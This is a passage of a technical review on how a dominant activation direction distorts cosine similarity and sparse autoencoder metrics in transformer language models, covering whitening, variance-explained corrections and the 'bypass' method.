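Results about the singular values of weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix amplifies different input directions, also enter this debate. Acharya and colleagues cite LASER, a method from Sharma and colleagues (2023), as improving reasoning by removing the top components of such matrices, and consider this consistent with their own findings. They seem to have the direction reversed. LASER stands for layer-selective rank reduction, and the standard way to reduce a matrix's rank is to keep the largest singular values and drop the smallest. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that a model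 can do without the top components. A large singular value also doesn't imply a high activation variance, because a matrix can strongly amplify a direction along which its input hardly varies.

The other spectrum describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. It is the one in which Zhao and Du associate syntax with steep directions and semantics with flat ones. To see how it relates to activations, consider a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$. Adding $\varepsilon u v^\top$ to $W$ changes the output by $\varepsilon (v^\top x)\,u$. If the input's size along $v$ is unrelated to the sensitivity along $u$, the curvature for this change is roughly

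$$\overline{(v^\top x)^2} \;\times\; \text{sensitivity of the loss to } u$$

A steep direction in weight space combines an input direction with a lot of activity and an output direction to which the loss is sensitive. If syntax does lie in steep directions, syntactic information could have high variance in the activations, or it could equally have low variance but a strong effect on the later layers. Curvature results therefore cannot determine where syntax lies in the activation spectrum.

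## How a dominant direction distorts similarity scores and sparse autoencoders

A direction can dominate a measurement even if it carries little information about the text. Cosine similarity sums products over coordinates and reconstruction error sums squared differences, so both depend mostly on the coordinates with the largest values.

### One large coordinate in a cosine

If $a = (10, 1, 0)$, $b = (2, 1, 0)$ and $c = (10, -1, 0)$, then outside the first coordinate, $a$ and $b$ are identical and $a$ and $c$ are opposite. But the cosine similarity of $a$ and $c$ is 0.98, higher than the 0.93 for $a$ and $b$. Dropping the first coordinate changes the similarity to −1 for $a$ and $c$ and to 1 for $a$ and $b$.

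A large coordinate does less harm if it is constant. If $b$ also started with 10, its cosine with $a$ would be 1, so the order would be right even though the offset would push all the scores close to 1. Unequal variance across coordinates can put the scores in the wrong order.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to cosine similarity in four transformers. They split the cosine into one term per coordinate, $u_i v_i/(\|u\|\|v\|)$, and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They then removed the coordinates with the largest average terms and measured how well the new cosines predicted the old ones ($r^2$, where 1 is perfect).

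| Model and layer | Share of mean cosine from top coordinate | $r^2$ without top coordinate | $r^2$ without top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 99.6% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Word2Vec | 3% | 0.998 | 0.99 |

GPT-2's top coordinate is mostly an offset. It supplies three quarters of the average cosine similarity, but removing it barely changes which pairs of tokens are similar, whereas removing the next two coordinates does. In BERT and XLNet, a single coordinate almost completely determines which tokens have similar vectors.

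These coordinates often respond to full stops and to the first position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between first-position tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for other tokens.

Timkey and van Schijndel also zeroed single coordinates in the last four layers and found that the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity don't have a similarly large effect on the model's predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing them had almost no effect. This doesn't hold for every model. When Macocco and colleagues zeroed all the outlier dimensions of newer models together, accuracy fell by up to 19 points.

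The simplest correction is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this on 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. Standardising improved agreement with the ratings in every model and layer except BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean was enough in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also vary a lot. After standardisation, the last layers matched people's ratings about as well as the middle ones, so at least part of the loss of word meaning that earlier studies reported in the last layers came from the similarity measure.

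### Whitening

Standardising works one coordinate at a time, so it fails when the dominant direction is spread over several coordinates. For example, it leaves the PC1 share of the earlier four-vector cloud at 90%. Whitening rescales along the principal components instead:

$$z = \Lambda^{-1/2}\,U^\top (x - \mu)$$

The columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues. For the four-vector cloud, whitening divides the long diagonal by 3 and the short one by 1, which leaves four points at equal distances from the origin. Every direction then has a variance of 1.

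Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, applied whitening to sentence vectors made by averaging BERT's first and last layers. On STS-B, a set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and rating rose from 59.0 to 71.3 (on a scale where 100 is perfect). That result used the mean and covariance of the benchmark's own sentences, without their ratings; taking them from a different collection of sentences gave 68.2. The correlation improved on five other sets but fell from 63.8 to 60.6 on a seventh, SICK-R.

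Keeping only the 256 highest-variance directions out of 768 before rescaling gave a score of 71.4 on STS-B, slightly better than keeping all of them, so the other 512 added nothing useful to sentence similarity. Whitening seems to help by reducing the weight of the few leading directions relative to the others in the top third, not by recovering meaning from the low-variance directions. However, these vectors are averages over tokens, which emphasises information about topic.

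Whitening is less suitable when its output goes to a trained classifier. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) reports that the usual form of whitening made classification worse. This is plausible, because a classifier can learn its own weight for each direction, and whitening scales up directions that may contain mostly noise.

#### Whitening before a sparse autoencoder

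Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whitened activations from the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B before training sparse autoencoders on them. They compared ReLU autoencoders, which are trained with a penalty proportional to the sum of their active entries, with TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest entries.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
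|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe on one entry | 75.7% | 81.2% | 75.4% | 80.9% |
| Success at removing a misleading cue | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Success at affecting one class only | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Variance explained | 81.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| Predictions preserved (1 is best) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Whitening improved single-entry probe scores for both types. The second and third rows show results from tests of whether deleting selected entries has a specific effect, such as removing gender from a classifier of professions. In these tests, whitening helped only the ReLU type, and that type's scores remained below those of the ordinary TopK type. The 372% improvement the paper reports is the rise from 0.02 to 0.10.

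However, the reconstructions explained about 4 percentage points less of the variance and preserved the model's predictions slightly less well. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that this is because whitening gives equal weight to all directions, including noisy ones. That can only be part of the explanation, because they undo the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, so errors along high-variance directions still contribute the most to the training loss.

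### Why variance explained misleads

Variance explained is the usual score for a sparse autoencoder. If $\hat x$ is the reconstruction of $x$, the unexplained fraction is

$$U = \frac{\text{average of } \|x-\hat x\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x-\mu\|^2}$$

and variance explained is $1-U$. Let $w$ be the PC1 share, $U_1$ the unexplained fraction along the first principal component, and $U_{\text{rest}}$ the unexplained fraction of everything else. Squared lengths along perpendicular directions add up, so

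$$U = w\,U_1 + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

One large direction is easy to rebuild, which makes $U_1$ close to zero. Then

$$U_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{U}{1-w}$$

Suppose the total variance is 100 and PC1 holds 99. An autoencoder that reconstructs PC1 perfectly and half of the remaining variance has an error of 0.5, so it explains 99.5% of the variance even though it misses half of what distinguishes most tokens.

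Delisle and Tan measured both fractions on 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia text that the autoencoders had not seen:

| Model | Variance explained | Missed outside PC1 | Ratio of $U_{\text{rest}}$ to $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 99.56% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.17% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 99.14% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.33% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
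| Gemma-2-9B | 93.33% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

Of the nine models they measured this way, Qwen has the best headline score but the worst reconstruction of everything outside PC1. The ratios match $1/(1-w)$ to within 0.2%. The formula follows algebraically from the assumption that almost none of the error lies along PC1, so the match confirms that assumption.

The autoencoder can still be useful despite missing 33%. On a similar sample, keeping the 64 principal components after PC1 in Qwen would miss 59% of the variance outside PC1.

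Many published autoencoders are much less affected because their developers normalised the activations or left out extreme tokens. For an autoencoder that OpenAI released for GPT-2, the ratio is 10.9 on raw activations but 1.03 on the normalised activations it was trained to reconstruct. The ratio is about 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, a newer set of autoencoders from Google. Qwen Scope's developers dropped extremely long vectors during training. The ratio is between 92 and 220 in the early and middle layers if an evaluation includes these vectors, and about 1.03 if it leaves them out.

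### Important entries that do not recur

Researchers often rank an autoencoder's entries by importance, measured as the rise in the model's loss when an entry is set to zero. Delisle and Tan trained the same TopK autoencoders from several random starting points and counted an entry as recurring if another run had an entry whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important entries did not recur in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen ones.

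Their explanation is that a TopK autoencoder can rebuild one direction in infinitely many ways. Suppose a token's vector is (1000, 0, 0). One entry along (1, 0, 0) can rebuild it, but so can two entries along (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), each with a coefficient of 1,000, because their sideways parts cancel. Another run might use (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87). The cosine between entries from the two runs is only 0.25, so none would count as recurring. TopK limits the number of active entries but not the size of their coefficients, so with 64 entries available, all these solutions are equally good.

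This also explains why the entries seem important. Deleting one of the pair leaves a sideways error of 870, which may be far longer than an ordinary token's whole vector. Delisle and Tan deleted only the sideways part of each top-50 entry and left its PC1 part in place. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as deleting the whole entry. The ranking therefore mostly reflects the loss of cancellation rather than a contribution from that entry that the language model depends on.

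Only about 1% of the entries in each dictionary (38 to 106) are partly aligned with PC1, and at most 2.6% of them recur. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active entries in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen are at least slightly aligned with PC1.

#### Tests of the cause

Several experiments support this account, though not every detail of it:

- Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on the sum of the coefficients, which makes one aligned entry cheaper than a cancelling pair. In GPT-2, recurrence among the top 50 rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%.
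- They started one entry along PC1 and then trained as usual. Recurrence rose from 5.5% to 68%, but the autoencoder missed 16.5% of the variance outside PC1 instead of 14.9%.
- They ranked GPT-2's entries without counting the loss at the first position. Recurrence rose from 5.5% to 70% with no retraining.
- They replaced each active value with another typical nonzero value instead of zero. This gave 83% recurrence in GPT-2 but only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B, so the method of deletion explains much of the problem in one model and less in the other.

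With the penalty, the number of partly aligned entries rose from 65 to 1,307, although the simple argument predicts that one aligned entry would replace the cancelling ones. Most of the partly aligned entries now recurred across runs, so the penalty evidently makes runs settle on similar solutions, but these solutions are more complicated than a single entry along PC1.

### Setting the first component aside

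To repair this, Delisle and Tan subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the autoencoder on what remains, and add the component back before the activation returns to the language model. They call this method "bypass". Replacing activations with their reconstructions increases the language model's loss, and the last column shows how much bypass reduces that increase.

| Model | Top 50 recurring, before | After | Missed outside PC1, before | After | Reduction in extra loss |
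|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 99.5% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 44% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6% | 92% | 22.7% | 22.3% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87% | 93.5% | 20.8% | 20.6% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92% | 94.5% | 21.7% | 21.5% | 3% |

The reconstruction gain is large only in Qwen. Bypass stores one extra number per token, the PC1 coefficient, but this accounts for little of Qwen's gain, because Bypass kept 99% of the gain with 63 entries instead of 64.

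For an existing autoencoder, excluding from the ranking every entry whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01 works nearly as well for recurrence. The top 50 remaining entries recurred 77.5% to 96% of the time.

Entries from the corrected ranking are also more useful for grammar. In the test of whether edits can switch a model's preference between *is* and *are*, edits to five of the original top 50 entries never succeeded in Pythia-1.4B. With bypass, they succeeded 37.5% of the time in Pythia, but only 7% in GPT-2 and 2% in Qwen. These edits leave the stored PC1 coefficient unchanged, so at least some of the information Pythia uses for agreement lies outside its dominant direction.

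With bypass, between 44% and 68% of all entries recur, about the same as without it, so bypass does not make autoencoders reproducible in general. It also changed accuracy on four text-classification tasks by less than one point on average. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe what activates an entry and another use the description to predict activations, with 0.5 as the chance score. Bypass raised scores for the top entries from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B but lowered them from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. The dominant direction itself remains unexplained, even though deleting it greatly increases the loss in some models.

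Whitening is an alternative when one direction is extremely dominant. In Qwen, it reduced the unexplained variance outside PC1 by 39%, compared with 38% for bypass with the same number of coefficients. It also lowered the loss with reconstructed activations from 2.50 to 2.46. However, total unexplained variance rose to 2.4 times its original value, so choosing by variance explained would have meant rejecting the better autoencoder. In GPT-2, whitening slightly increased the loss.

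The recurrence problem does not occur where PC1 is less dominant. Neither Gemma-2 model has it, and in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the PC1 share is 11%, 96% of the top 50 recur without repair. The problem also depends on the type of autoencoder. With the ReLU type, which penalises large coefficients, 95% to 100% of the top 50 recurred in all eight models tested, including Qwen. The correction to variance explained still applies to the ReLU type, because it follows from the spectrum.

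### Attention outputs and entries that never activate

Low-variance directions can also cause problems. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured the vectors that attention layers add to the residual stream. Their effective rank was about 60% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream and for MLP outputs. The pattern held in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

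An effective rank of 90% can be consistent with the PC1 share of 97% in Llama-3.1-8B because Wang and colleagues left out vectors of extreme length and computed the entropy from singular values. The second choice alone makes a large difference. If one direction held 97% of the variance and the other 4,095 shared the rest equally, the effective rank would be 1.5 from eigenvalues and about 2,760 from singular values.

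They also measured how much of the loss from deleting every component at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B could be recovered by keeping only the leading ones. Recovering 99% took 39% of the dimensions for attention outputs and 97% for the residual stream. Llama therefore appears to use nearly the whole stream, including its low-variance directions, which agrees with Salfati's results for GPT-2.

The low rank of attention outputs comes largely from the matrix that combines the heads. Each head writes into its own subspace, and together the heads could fill the whole stream if their subspaces did not overlap. Wang and colleagues found that the combining matrix shrinks many directions, especially those with low variance.

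Layers with a lower effective rank had more dead entries, those that never activated in 10 million tokens. This is probably because training starts from random directions. Many of these point largely into parts of the space where attention outputs hardly vary, so the entries rarely become active enough to learn. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues projected the starting directions onto the highest-variance components. Together with a change of optimiser, this reduced the share of dead entries from 87% to below 1% in autoencoders with a million entries on Llama's attention outputs.

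The new starting directions were not enough at that size, so low rank is not the only cause. They also made little difference for activations without a clear low-rank structure. The other change was a switch to SparseAdam, a version of Adam that updates an entry only when it receives a gradient. Wang and colleagues call low rank a root cause in one place, but in their discussion they leave open whether it is a cause.

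### Reading a score or a plot

A few checks catch most of these problems when a paper reports variance explained:

- Divide the unexplained fraction by one minus the PC1 share. If an autoencoder explains 98% of the variance and the PC1 share is 90%, it may miss up to 20% of the rest. This is an upper limit, because any error along PC1 lowers the true figure.
- Compare the score with the PC1 share itself. Rebuilding only PC1 in Qwen-2.5-7B would already explain 99.9% of the variance.
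- Find out whether the evaluation includes first positions, special tokens and very long vectors, and whether it measures error before or after normalisation. Scores that differ in these respects are not comparable.
- Look for the model's loss with the reconstruction in place, which can improve while variance explained gets worse.

The percentages on the axes are the first thing to check in a plot of two principal components. If the first axis holds 97% of the variance and the second 1%, equal distances on the page can represent very different distances in the data, because plotting software usually stretches each axis to fill the frame. Colouring the points by token position and vector length will show whether the first axis mainly separates a few massive activations from everything else. If it does, recomputing the components without those tokens is better than plotting the second and third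 components of the original data, which may not remove the tokens' influence completely.

Clusters in the new plot may still reflect word frequency, so showing that they reflect parts of speech requires comparing words of similar frequency. A plot without clusters is weak evidence that a distinction is missing, because nouns and verbs could overlap along the first two components but separate along the third.
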